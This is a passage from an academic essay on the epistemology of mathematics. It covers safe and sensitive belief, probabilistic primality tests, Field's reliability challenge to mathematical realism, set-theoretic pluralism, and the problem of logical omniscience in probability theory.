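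Collin concludes that possible worlds are the wrong tool because they represent ways the world could have been. Describing Joe's luck requires ways the world might be, given what he has worked out, which Collin calls scenarios. A scenario is a full description of how things might be, and it is possible for a thinker unless they have ruled it out by reasoning alone. It can therefore contain false arithmetic. For example, someone who has not multiplied 56 by 83 has not ruled out a scenario in which the product is 4,642 instead of the correct 4,648. Collin counts a belief as safe if, among the scenarios where the thinker forms it in the same way, it is true in most of the nearby ones and all of the very close ones.

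This seems to give the right result for both coins. The mathematician has not ruled out scenarios in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and in some of these the coin lands heads and she believes the theorem anyway.

However, we still have to say which scenarios are close. Collin admits that this is a problem even outside mathematics. If someone believes by luck that water is H₂O, a scenario in which the oceans are made of another substance may be too distant to make the belief unsafe. The opposite worry arises for a person with a working calculator, who has not ruled out by reasoning alone that 131,071 is composite and that her calculator has made a mistake. We want to call that scenario distant because her calculator would have to malfunction, whereas Sam's would display "prime" without any further fault. This amounts to ranking scenarios by how likely the error is, and mathematicians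 can put a limit on that probability for some methods.

### A test whose error rate has a known limit

The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime without looking for its divisors. Gary Miller published the original version in 1976, and Michael Rabin added random choices in 1980. To test 221, we subtract 1 and halve the result until it is odd, which gives 220, 110 and 55. We then choose a random number from 1 to 220, called the base, raise it to the power 55, and find the remainder after dividing by 221. If the remainder is 1 or 220, 221 passes the round. If not, we square the remainder and divide by 221 again, and 221 passes if the new remainder is 220.

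A prime always passes the test. If n is prime and we kept squaring up to the power n − 1, the remainder would be 1. For a prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. Going back from the final 1, we must therefore find either an n − 1 or only 1s back to the start.

With base 2, the remainders for 221 are 128 and then 30, so 221 fails. This proves that it is composite without finding its factors, 13 and 17. With base 21, the remainders are 200 and then 220, so 221 passes. It also passes with bases 1, 47, 174, 200 and 220, for a total of 6 of the 220 possible bases, or about 2.7%. Rabin proved that no composite number above 4 passes for more than a quarter of its bases. A composite number therefore passes ten independent random rounds with probability at most 1/4¹⁰, which is less than one in a million.

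That is the probability that a composite number passes. People who use the test usually want the probability that a number that has passed is prime, which also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested. Near 10^100, about 1 odd number in 115 is prime. If we test 11,500 random odd numbers of that size, about 100 are prime, and all of these pass. If each of the other 11,400 passed one round with probability 1/4, about 2,850 composite numbers would also pass, and only 3.4% of the numbers that passed would be prime. After ten rounds, the same calculation gives about 99.99%. Most composite numbers fail far more often than this worst case assumes. But if someone gives us only composite numbers, every number that passes is composite, no matter how many rounds we run.

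The test also gives an exact example of the generality problem. Suppose a tester saves time by always using base 2. She will never be wrong about odd numbers from 3 to 2,045. The first composite number to pass is 2,047, which is 23 × 89. It is also 2¹¹ − 1, and every number of the form 2ᵖ − 1, where p is an odd prime, passes with base 2. On numbers of that form, her test is no better than Sam's damaged calculator. Suppose she tests 127, which is 2⁷ − 1, and correctly concludes that it is prime. Her method cannot go wrong if we describe it as using base 2 on odd numbers from 3 to 2,045, but if we describe it as using base 2 on numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1, it would have returned "prime" for any such number she entered.

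### Does passing the test give knowledge?

Mathematicians do not accept the random version of the test as a proof. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no good epistemic grounds for this, meaning grounds that concern knowledge and truth. They accept proofs that are long, incomplete or partly done by computer, and the risk of error in some of these may be greater than 1/4¹⁰⁰. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list the next year, Fallis suggested that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, ought to publish results confirmed by such tests. But he accepts in *Probabilistic proofs* that a low risk of error does not settle the matter, because one must also show that conventional proofs have no other epistemic benefit that the tests lack.

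Another message on the list, also titled *Probabilistic proofs*, compares such tests with the evidence for the unproved Riemann hypothesis. The writer would bet his life against $1,000 that a number was prime if it had passed 500 rounds on his own computer and on those of two referees, but he would not make the same bet on the hypothesis. The evidence for it was strong but put no numerical limit on the probability of error.

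Easwaran, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, defends the mathematicians' practice on the ground that one mathematician can hand a proof to another, who can check it without trusting the first. The tests lack this benefit. Suppose someone reports that 221 passed six rounds, with bases 1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220. A reader can check every calculation and will find no mistake, but the report is evidence only if the bases were random, and the reader has to take the author's word for that. Running new rounds would provide new evidence but would not check the old. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, concedes that his earlier work had considered only what proofs do for individual mathematicians. Easwaran's argument explains well why journals want proofs, but it may not show that someone who ran the test honestly doesn't know the result.

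Hamami argues in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* that she does not know that n is prime. Suppose the test did give her this knowledge. She also knows that no base can reveal a prime as composite, so she could infer that any base she has not tried will not reveal n as composite. Hamami compares believing this about an untried base to believing, before the draw, that a lottery ticket will lose. Most philosophers deny that anyone can know a ticket will lose from the odds alone, however good the odds are. If she does not know what will happen with the next base, she cannot know that n is prime.

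Easwaran had already pointed out that if n were composite, the test would very probably have revealed it, whereas the holder of a winning lottery ticket has no warning before the draw. Hamami agrees that this is an improvement on the lottery, but replies that it does not extend to the claim that the next base will not reveal n as composite. If that claim were false, the tester would still believe it beforehand, because n has already passed the earlier rounds. Here Hamami takes the results of those rounds as given. If we also take them as given for the claim that n is prime, the tester would still believe that claim if it were false, so Easwaran's difference disappears for both claims. The difference holds for both if we take only the method as given, because a composite n would very probably have failed an earlier round. Hamami therefore needs another reason to treat the untried bases like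 lottery tickets.

Miller's original version raises a different problem. It uses no random choices and tries every base up to a limit, which for a number near 10^100 is about 106,000. Miller's proof that it never errs assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, someone who used the test correctly in 2000 could not have got a false answer in any possible world. But nobody had proved the hypothesis by then, so she had not ruled out that it was false and that the test sometimes failed. Her belief could therefore fully meet Williamson's or Pritchard's standard of safety even though she had no proof that it did.

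### Error rates across many statements

We can also compare safety and sensitivity by counting right and wrong answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 statements are true and 100 are false, and a method affirms 95% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. It affirms 855 truths and 40 falsehoods, so about 95.5% of its affirmations are true, even though it affirms two in five of the false statements.

The 95.5% is analogous to safety because it is how often the reasoner is right when she believes something. Sensitivity corresponds to the 60% of false statements that the method does not affirm. Sherrilyn Roush has developed a similar theory of knowledge, which replaces Nozick's counterfactuals with conditional probabilities.

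This is only an analogy, because the modal conditions concern a single belief and what happens in close worlds, while the percentages count verdicts on different statements, each of which is either true in every world or false in every world. The 40 mistakes might all concern geometry and have little bearing on a belief about primes. Williamson also denies that safety means a small risk. If someone is safe from being shot by each person who might shoot her, she is safe from being shot, but many small risks can add up to a large one. Each of the method's affirmations is very likely to be true, but if its errors are independent, the chance that 20 affirmations are all true is only about 40%.

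The analogy is still useful because it shows how much the percentage of affirmations that are true depends on the choice of statements. If only 100 of the 1,000 statements were true, the same method would affirm 95 truths and 360 falsehoods, so only 21% of its affirmations would be true. It would still avoid affirming 60% of the false statements. On the original list, a method that affirmed everything would be right 90% of the time.

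In *Beware of Safety*, Piller thinks that philosophers have confused a belief that is safely true with a believer who is safe from error. He argues that we want right answers to our questions, whatever those answers are, which requires us to respond differently to truths and falsehoods. Someone who affirms every statement does not do this, even if most of the statements are true. Similarly, Sam's damaged calculator would be right every time if he only ever entered primes, but it still would not distinguish primes from other numbers.

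## Can the reliability of mathematical intuition be explained?

Sam could discover that his calculator is broken by entering 4 and seeing it display "prime". Intuitions about axioms are harder to test. A mathematician can trace a theorem back through the statements used to prove it, but eventually she reaches axioms, which she accepts without proof. If her intuition about those is wrong, she has nothing more basic to check them against.

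The axiom of choice is a standard example. It states that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, some set contains exactly one member from each. For infinitely many pairs of shoes, the left shoes form such a set. For infinitely many pairs of identical socks, no rule picks out one sock from each pair, but by the axiom such a set still exists. If the other usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain so whether we add the axiom of choice or its denial. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, points out that mathematicians study and understand universes of sets in which the axiom fails, so its denial is intelligible in a way that a square circle is not. He asks how, then, anyone knows that the axiom is true.

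Not every axiom raises this question. The rule that a × b = b × a holds in some of the structures that mathematicians call groups and fails in others, so adopting it as an axiom only specifies which groups we are talking about. The axioms of PA seem different, because they are meant to describe the natural numbers and could be wrong about them.

### Reasons to believe and explanations of success

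Someone who asks why we should trust the axioms may want a reason to believe them, or may want to know how people got them right. These are separate questions, since people had good reason to trust their eyes long before anyone could explain how eyes work.

Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that we tend to believe axioms because we can see that their consequences are true, much as physicists accept a law because of what it predicts. For instance, we are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than of any principle of set theory we might derive it from. W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that science cannot do without mathematics, so anyone who believes the science should also believe the mathematics it uses. Their argument doesn't cover the higher parts of set theory, which no science uses and which Quine dismissed as "mathematical recreation".

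Mark Colyvan thinks that Quine's answer also explains why mathematical beliefs are reliable, since we test them against observation along with the rest of science. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane (2015) replies that this confuses the two demands. Successful tests may give us a reason to believe in numbers, but they do not explain how our beliefs about numbers came to match the facts. Physicists can describe how electrons affect an instrument and how the instrument affects an observer, but nobody has a similar account for sets.

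### Benacerraf's problem and Field's version

Paul Benacerraf made the missing story into a problem in 1973, in a paper called "Mathematical Truth". We can set out his argument, as Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, describes it, in four steps:

1. A person knows that a statement is true only if some causal relation connects her to the things it is about.
2. Taken at face value, mathematical statements are about abstract objects such as numbers and sets.
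3. Abstract objects do not take part in causal relations.
4. So if we take mathematical statements at face value, nobody knows that they are true.

Few philosophers now accept the first premise. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the causal theory of knowledge in 1967, meant it only for empirical knowledge and later gave it up even there. The theory has trouble with general truths. For example, we know that everyone will die, although people not yet born have had no effect on us.

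Hartry Field produced a version that does not depend on any theory of knowledge:

1. Suppose that our mathematical beliefs are mostly true and that we have some reason to hold them.
2. If it appears impossible, even in principle, to explain why our beliefs about a subject are mostly true, this undermines those beliefs.
3. If mathematical facts do not depend on minds or language, it does appear impossible in principle to explain why our beliefs about them are mostly true.
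4. So anyone who thinks that mathematical facts are independent in this way should give up either that view or their mathematical beliefs.

Mathematical realism is the view that mathematical facts are independent in this way. Field thinks realism makes the truth of our mathematical beliefs "a huge coincidence". He grants that the beliefs are true, so realists don't have to persuade a sceptic and may use mathematics to explain our reliability, just as biologists use their eyes to investigate eyesight. Realists also don't need to have an explanation yet, as long as one seems possible.

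### If neither the truths nor the beliefs could easily have differed

Field's argument depends on what counts as explaining why mathematical beliefs are mostly true. Clarke-Doane suggests that realists might reasonably be expected to show that the beliefs are safe or sensitive, and argues that realists can probably show both.

Even if our mathematical beliefs are true, they could be unsafe in two ways. The facts could easily have been different without our beliefs changing, or we could easily have had different beliefs about the same facts. Mathematical facts could not have been different, which rules out the first. Evolution may rule out the second, at least for simple arithmetic. An ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave, then three more, and later saw four leave, needed to believe that one was still inside. If people were more or less bound to believe that 2 + 3 = 5, and it is true, they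 could not easily have been wrong about it. Clarke-Doane then extends the argument to more advanced theories. These are also safe if they are the best way to systematise our simple beliefs and our ways of generalising are safe.

Sensitivity is even easier to show, because on the standard account of counterpossibles every belief in a necessary truth is sensitive. Field could insist on an account that uses impossible worlds, but then some everyday beliefs would be insensitive too. A few philosophers hold that atoms arranged in the shape of a car do not make up any further object, so there are no cars. If they were right, everything would look the same and we would still believe in cars. Field does not want to cast doubt on that belief, so he cannot fairly treat insensitivity as a reason to doubt arithmetic.

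Clarke-Doane makes a similar point about the supposed coincidence. A necessary truth has an objective probability of 1. If the probability that we would come to believe it was 0.99, the probability that it would be true and we would believe it was also 0.99. So our success was not improbable, and it is hard to see what remains to be explained.

One difficulty is that the argument assumes the beliefs are true. A school might have taught for generations that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, and could not easily have taught anything else. A pupil could correctly reason that if the number is prime, her belief is both safe and sensitive, because the number could not have been composite and she could not easily have believed otherwise. But the number is composite, since it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Clarke-Doane accepts this limit. Field granted the truth of our beliefs to argue against realists on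 their own terms, and the reply does not show that those beliefs are justified, as a theologian could give the same reply about beliefs in God.

The evolutionary premise also supports beliefs about groups of lions better than beliefs about numbers as such, and it gives little support to the axioms of set theory, where we most need it. Clarke-Doane noted in 2015 that even if we could not easily have believed that 1 + 1 = 3, such simple facts do not settle which mathematical theories to accept. Elsewhere, Clarke-Doane argues that our beliefs about sets would be unsafe if only one set theory were true, since we could easily have accepted a different one.

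### Modal Security

Even where our beliefs are safe and sensitive, Field could say that something else about them needs explaining. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) examines a principle that would rule this out. According to Modal Security, evidence that undermines our belief in a statement gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe.

Undermining evidence casts doubt on the grounds for a belief, whereas rebutting evidence suggests directly that the belief is false. Schechter (2018), in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, gives an example of each. If I believe there is paper in my drawer, finding the drawer empty rebuts my belief. If I believe a wall is red because it looks red, learning that a red light is shining on it undermines my belief, although the wall may still be red. Modal Security fits this second case, because the wall would have looked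 red even if it had been white. It also fits someone who learns that a pill has been giving her beliefs at random, since she could easily have ended up with the opposite beliefs. If the principle is true, and Field's challenge gives us no reason to doubt that our beliefs are safe and sensitive, the challenge cannot undermine them.

Critics have looked for evidence that undermines a belief without giving any such reason. For example, if Jan learns that the computer he uses to identify primes was stuck for its last ten answers, he should stop trusting those answers, even though all ten happened to be correct. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply by applying Williamson's repair, which makes Jan's beliefs unsafe for the same reason as Sam's.

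Clarke-Doane and Baras then consider Aya, whose computer gives the same correct answers in every possible world. She gets evidence that it has been using a random number generator. No number she could have entered would have given her a wrong answer, but she still seems to lose her reason to trust the machine. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that she may have been using the method of trusting a random number generator, which is usually unsafe. They also doubt that the case makes sense, because a generator that could not have produced any other answer is hardly random. The second reply is persuasive, but the first brings back the generality problem. They admit that, without a settled way to describe methods, Modal Security is less useful against arguments like Field's than one might hope.

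Schechter gives a counterexample that involves no random process. Suppose we discover that some of our intuitions about necessary truths are a side effect of our ancestors evolving to walk upright, because the easiest way to evolve walking involved a brain that also produced those intuitions. This suggests that we could not easily have had different intuitions, but it also seems to remove our reason to trust the ones we have. Clarke-Doane and Baras say of such cases in general that either we could easily have been wrong, which makes the beliefs unsafe, or the worlds in which we are wrong are so remote that it is hard to see why they should matter. This does not seem to answer the worry, because someone who learned where her intuitions came from would wonder whether they were true in the actual world, and knowing that she could not easily have had different ones would not help.

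### A match between beliefs and facts

Schechter takes reliability to mean that most of the beliefs we actually have are true. He imagines tossing a coin 1,000 times and getting heads on the 168 prime-numbered tosses and no others. A physicist might explain each toss by the motion of the coin and the air currents in the room, but we would still want to know why the heads fell on the primes, and we would suspect that someone had tampered with the coin. Similarly, explaining why we hold each mathematical belief and why each is true may not explain why our beliefs match the truth.

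The coin also shows why inevitability may not be enough, since the pattern would be just as suspicious if the laws of physics had determined every toss in advance. Clarke-Doane could reply that nobody has said what the missing explanation would consist of, or why its absence should undermine beliefs that were almost bound to be true. Schechter concedes that he has no general theory of explanation, but he also asks for less than Field does. He thinks an unexplained match counts against the realist's views taken together, and that giving up elementary mathematics would usually be the least plausible response. We might instead reject realism or tolerate the tension.

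Topey (2020), in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility*, proposes that an explanation should show that we could hardly have gone wrong, given the ways our own world might turn out to be. These possibilities resemble Collin's scenarios, but we can rule one out only if we are completely certain that it is false. Even if numbers exist necessarily, we are not completely certain that they do, so we must consider worlds without them. If realism is true, numbers have no effect on our brains, so we would presumably believe in them in those worlds too.

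To show that these are the right possibilities to consider, Topey uses "Julius" to name whoever invented the zipper in the actual world. That was Whitcomb Judson, but suppose a rival nearly finished a similar design first. In a close world where the rival succeeded, it is false that Julius invented the zipper, because the name still refers to Judson. People there who fixed the name as we did still believe that Julius invented it. By the usual standard our belief is therefore unsafe, but we are in no danger of being wrong, because if it turned out that the rival had invented the zipper, "Julius" would have been our name for the rival all along.

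This is a good reason to think that the necessity of mathematics does not settle Field's challenge. But the new standard may also threaten beliefs that Field wants to keep. Clarke-Doane raised a similar objection in 2015 to tests that use every world we can intelligibly imagine. We can imagine that particles arranged like a rock make up no rock, and we would still believe in rocks if that were so. Topey agrees that ordinary sensitivity is too demanding. A juror with strong evidence of guilt may believe that nobody framed the defendant. She would believe this even if someone had planted all the evidence, but that does not undermine her belief. Defending the challenge therefore requires a modified condition, which Topey's paper does not work out.

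### Many true set theories

Realists can also adopt mathematical pluralism, the view that if we had accepted different axioms, those would have been true as well. Smith introduces this view using geometry in *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics*. In Euclid's geometry, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. This is false in other geometries, but most people think each geometry is true of its own kind of line. Pluralists similarly think that the axiom of choice is true of some kinds of set and its denial is true of others.

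Pluralism goes further than the theorem of logic that every consistent theory has a model, meaning a structure that makes its sentences true. A model may give the word "set" an unintended meaning. Clarke-Doane's *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem* explains that, for pluralists, each consistent set theory is satisfied by some objects in the standard sense. If pluralists are right, a student who went to a different university and learned to reject the axiom of choice would have true beliefs about different sets. Field accepts that views of this type answer his challenge.

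Pluralism is harder to accept for arithmetic. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so we can add the statement "PA is inconsistent" to it without creating a contradiction. If this enlarged theory were as true as any other, there would be no single fact about whether someone could derive a contradiction from PA in finitely many steps. Smith reports that Clarke-Doane finds this unacceptable and counts a theory as true only if it implies nothing false about the ordinary natural numbers. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) still combines realism with pluralism about everything except arithmetic.

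Even in set theory, pluralism does not make every belief safe. Inconsistent theories are still false, so pluralists must explain why mathematicians usually avoid them. They appeal to our ability to work out what follows from what. Smith raises a further problem. Suppose an expert who rejects pluralism denies the axiom of choice and insists that she is talking about the same sets as her colleagues. Pluralists must either say that she is mistaken about what she believes or admit that she has a false belief, which many of us could easily have shared.

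### Axioms and their consequences

Our ability to work out what follows from axioms is easier to explain, because proof and computation can expose our mistakes. For example, someone who had checked that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 might feel sure that it is always prime. She could discover her mistake with one calculation, because when n is 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41². PA also proves this result.

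Students get many such corrections from exercises, and mathematicians get them when a proof fails or a colleague finds a counterexample. Over time, their guesses about what they can prove should improve. We can explain this without supposing that anyone has contact with abstract objects. A proof is a finite series of symbols, and checking it, by hand or by computer, is a physical process whose result can affect what people believe. Training also makes intuitions depend on the axioms. In a geometry with no parallel lines, the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°, and someone who works in it eventually comes to expect this. If she had trained on Euclid's axioms, she would have expected exactly 180°, because the two sets of axioms have different consequences. We can therefore test whether intuitions respond to the facts without imagining that any mathematical truth is false.

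Training cannot explain everything, because even beginners need some ability to reason to learn from corrections. Schechter suggests that evolution could explain this ability, since reliable deduction may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. He offers this to show that such an explanation is possible, and suspects that the full explanation also involves social and cultural influences.

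Feedback is also available for only some questions about consequences. If a claim about all natural numbers is false, the first counterexample may be too large for anyone to find. Checking any number of proofs without finding a contradiction does not show that the axioms are consistent. We have to hope that intuitions trained on settled cases are also reliable for these questions.

Feedback can sometimes refute axioms. In 1902 Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had built as a foundation for arithmetic. But false axioms can also pass every such test. If PA is consistent, one example is the theory that adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. This theory falsely implies that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA, but for any particular number, it correctly implies that this number does not encode one. It gets every finite calculation right, so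 feedback on calculations would never reveal the false axiom to someone who had learned the theory.

Calculation cannot give us evidence for the axiom of choice over its denial, because Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that any statement about the natural numbers provable from the usual axioms of set theory is also provable without choice. Some stronger axioms do have new consequences for arithmetic. For example, the axiom that a certain very large kind of infinite set exists implies that the usual axioms are consistent. A contradiction in the usual axioms would refute this stronger axiom, but the failure to find one supports any other axiom with the same implication just as well.

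We are left with Russell's method of judging axioms by whether their consequences seem true, but intuitions about this conflict. The axiom of choice seems obvious to many people, but it implies that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Experts also disagree about the axiom of constructibility. According to this axiom, every set appears in a hierarchy that we build in stages, using only sets definable from earlier stages. Gödel thought its consequences were implausible, while Keith Devlin thought it tended to settle problems correctly. Clarke-Doane contrasts this with the dispute in physics over dark matter, where both sides try to account for the same measurements. Set theorists disagree about the data themselves, so a student may learn to find the axiom of constructibility natural or absurd depending on who teaches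 her, and she cannot discover by calculation that her teacher was wrong.

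## Why standard probability excludes mathematical doubt, and the first repairs

A student who accepts all of her teacher's axioms will still be unsure about many of their consequences. People use probability theory to decide how sure to be about coins, weather and medical tests, but its standard form requires her to be certain of everything that follows from the axioms she accepts.

### Certainty about every theorem

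Two of the standard rules are enough to show this. A statement that logic guarantees has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose A implies B. Then B is true whenever A is true, and B may also be true when A is false. So P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A.

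A proof in PA has finitely many steps and so uses finitely many axioms. Let A be those axioms joined by "and", and let B be the theorem. A student who is certain of every axiom must be certain of A, and therefore of B. Even if she is only 95% sure that the axioms in the proof are all true, she must be at least 95% sure of the theorem, however long the proof is. For example, she must be at least 95% sure that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite before she has done any multiplication.

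This is logical omniscience, and it seems too demanding. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objects that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of a logic student who has just learned to use truth tables. Her teacher asks her about the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true whatever p and q are. It is surely not irrational for her to start out unsure and grow more confident as she fills in each of the four rows.

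In *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz warns against reading too much into such cases. He points out that credence is a theoretical term, so we never directly observe someone having a credence below 1 in a necessary truth. We observe people saying that they don't know the 12th digit of pi, complaining about correct change because they miscounted it, or making stupid moves at chess. A defender of omniscience could try to explain all this differently, perhaps as uncertainty about which number a description picks out. But the defender would still have to say how much someone who hasn't calculated the digit should bet on it.

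### The betting argument

The best-known argument for the rules of probability, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about bets. It assumes that someone with credence p in a statement should pay any price below p × $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if the statement is true.

Suppose a student is 60% sure that some large number is divisible by 6, but 50% sure that it is not divisible by 3. She will pay $5.90 for a ticket that pays $10 if the number is divisible by 6, and $4.90 for one that pays $10 if it is not divisible by 3. Any number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, so at most one ticket can pay, and if she buys both she spends $10.80 to get back at most $10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a person is safe from every Dutch book if and only if her credences obey the laws of probability. James Joyce later gave a similar argument about accuracy,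 in which for any credences that break the laws, there are others that are closer to the truth in every possible world.

Both arguments seem fair to this student, who could have noticed the connection between 6 and 3. They are much less fair to anyone who wondered whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime before the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite. Marin Mersenne had listed it as prime in 1644. A reader of Mersenne who paid one cent for a ticket worth $10 if the number was prime would have lost that cent in every possible world, and would therefore count as irrational, even though no bookmaker of the time could have known that the bet was safe to offer.

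A guaranteed loss shows bad reasoning only if the bettor could have foreseen it. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, therefore asks which bets are fair for people who are unsure what they can prove, and considers markets whose traders have limited computing power. Logical induction makes a similar idea precise.

### No program can be coherent about arithmetic

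No program can compute coherent credences that give probability 1 to PA, however long it runs on each sentence. Faster computers therefore cannot make a reasoner omniscient about arithmetic.

Proving this takes more than the fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems. A coherent reasoner is certain of every theorem, but it may also be certain of sentences that PA cannot prove, so we could not use its certainty as a test for theorems. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) sets out the further argument in full.

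Suppose that a program could compute such credences to any precision we asked for. We list all the sentences of arithmetic and use the program to build a set T:

1. Take the first sentence and its negation. Their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Compute both to greater and greater precision until one is definitely above 0, and put that one in T.
2. Take the second sentence. Compute the probability that it is true together with the sentence already in T, and the probability that its negation is. These add up to the probability of the sentence in T, which is above 0, so again at least one of them is above 0. Add whichever we confirm first.
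3. Continue down the list in the same way, always keeping the probability that everything in T is true above 0.

At each step, we have to run the two computations side by side. If one probability is exactly 0, we can never confirm this by computing it, since every approximation leaves room for some tiny positive number, but the other computation will finish.

T is complete because, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. It is computable because we can run a thousand steps to find out whether it contains the thousandth sentence. It is consistent with PA. If the sentences chosen so far contradicted PA, PA would prove that they are not all true, and a coherent reasoner would give their conjunction probability 0. T therefore contains every theorem of PA, since we could never have added a theorem's negation.

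Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed that no such set exists. Gödel's method of making sentences refer to themselves lets us write a sentence R that is true exactly if our procedure leaves R out of T. The procedure always reaches an answer about R, and PA can prove what that answer is. If the procedure puts R in T, PA therefore proves that R is false, so T contains both R and its negation. If the procedure leaves R out, PA proves R, so R must be in T after all. Both cases are impossible, so the program we started with cannot exist.

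This proof holds no matter how fast the program runs. Anyone who uses a program to judge arithmetical statements has to give up some coherence, give up some of PA, or accept credences that the program only approaches.

### How far out of reach?

Mercier and colleagues also ask how far coherent credences are from being computable. They start from Hilary Putnam's two demands on any theory of inductive reasoning, that its language be rich enough for science and that its probabilities be accessible enough for a learning machine to use.

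Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, made the first major attempt to meet both. Their language contains arithmetic and some empirical words. With the word "heads", for example, it can express the claim that toss n lands heads whenever n is prime. The arithmetical words always have their ordinary meaning, so a reasoner must be certain of every truth of arithmetic, whether or not anyone can prove it, and can doubt only claims about the tosses. The framework also includes the Gaifman condition, which requires the credence that every number has some property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that the numbers up to n all have it.

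Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such credences. This is much worse than being uncomputable, because a formula can define some uncomputable things, such as provability in PA. If a formula defined a reasoner's credences in this framework, we could use it to write another that picks out the arithmetical sentences with credence 1. These are exactly the true ones, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick them out.

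Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and proposed to call credences definable if a formula defines their values for simple statements about tosses, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple statements contain no arithmetic apart from names of numbers, so the proposal gives up the rich language that motivated the framework.

Requiring certainty only about PA's theorems does not solve the problem if we keep the Gaifman condition, as Goodstein's theorem shows. For each starting number, PA can prove by a finite calculation that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of the first n cases together, for every n. The Gaifman condition then requires certainty that all the sequences reach 0, although PA cannot prove that. Mercier and colleagues extend this reasoning step by step to more complicated statements,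 until the reasoner is certain of every truth of arithmetic and its probabilities again cannot be defined in arithmetic.

If we also drop the Gaifman condition, some definable credences do exist. We can go down the list of sentences and accept each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it. Accepted sentences get credence 1 and the others get 0. Averaging several such assignments, built from different starting assumptions, gives credences between 0 and 1.

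A program can approach these credences by guessing. It searches for refutations, changes its guesses whenever it finds one, and for each sentence eventually stops changing its guess. But nobody watching the program can tell whether a guess is final. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they often know how quickly their estimates improve, and there is no such guarantee here. Mercier and colleagues judge that, for finite beings, approaching the credences in this way is no better than missing them entirely. They also prove that we cannot do better while keeping coherence. No program can even produce lower bounds that rise towards the right values, because lower bounds for a sentence's negation would give upper bounds for the sentence, and the two together would let us compute its credence.

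### Learning that one statement implies another

Philosophers sought less demanding rules long before these results. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a person's probabilities can change as she thinks, even if she receives no new data. A chess player's credence that she will win may rise as she looks further ahead, although the pieces haven't moved. On this view, a reasoner need not be coherent yet, but she aims for coherence and approaches it as she discovers logical relations.

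The view gives her little guidance about what to believe in the meantime. Suppose her credence in a hypothesis H is 50%, and her credence that H and a prediction E are both true is 30%. She then learns that H implies E, so the two credences must become equal. She can lower her credence in H to 30%, raise the other to 50%, or raise both to 60%. Garber points out that evolving probability allows all three, so it does not determine whether the discovery supports H.

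Garber's more serious objection comes from the history of science. In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. The philosopher Clark Glymour noticed that standard probability theory cannot explain why this supported Einstein's theory. Einstein was already certain of the oddity, so taking it into account again could not change any of his credences. Garber replies that Einstein learned a logical fact, that his theory implied the oddity. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory. Evolving probability does no better, because it only requires the credence in the evidence E given the theory H to rise to 1, and for someone already certain of E it is 1 from the start.

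Garber's solution is to treat "H implies E" as a statement in its own right, which a person can be unsure of and then learn. Suppose Einstein was certain of E and had these credences before doing the calculation:

| | H implies E | H does not imply E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 20% | 10% |
| H is false | 20% | 50% |

His credence in H is 30%. When he learns that H implies E, only the first column remains, so his credence in H rises to 20/40, or 50%.

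To allow this, Garber gives up the idea of a single language for all of science. He compares the theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter for the problem. The scientist enters "H implies E" as a single unit with no internal structure, so coherence does not fix its probability. To give "implies" some of its meaning, Garber adds the rule that a person must give no credence to A and "A implies B" both being true while B is false. He proves that a person can follow this rule and still be uncertain about every such implication, except where A is a logical truth and B a logical falsehood.

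The drawback is that his rule captures very little of what "implies" means. Someone could be 99% sure that being divisible by 6 does not imply being divisible by 3 without violating Garber's theory. The theory is also still too strict, because it requires certainty about every statement that is true whatever the truth values of its parts, and the truth table for a statement with 50 parts has more than 10¹⁵ rows.

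Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence, and that the standard theory can solve it without such changes. Even if he is right about Einstein, the standard theory still wouldn't explain how the logic student should change her credences as she works through her truth table.

### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

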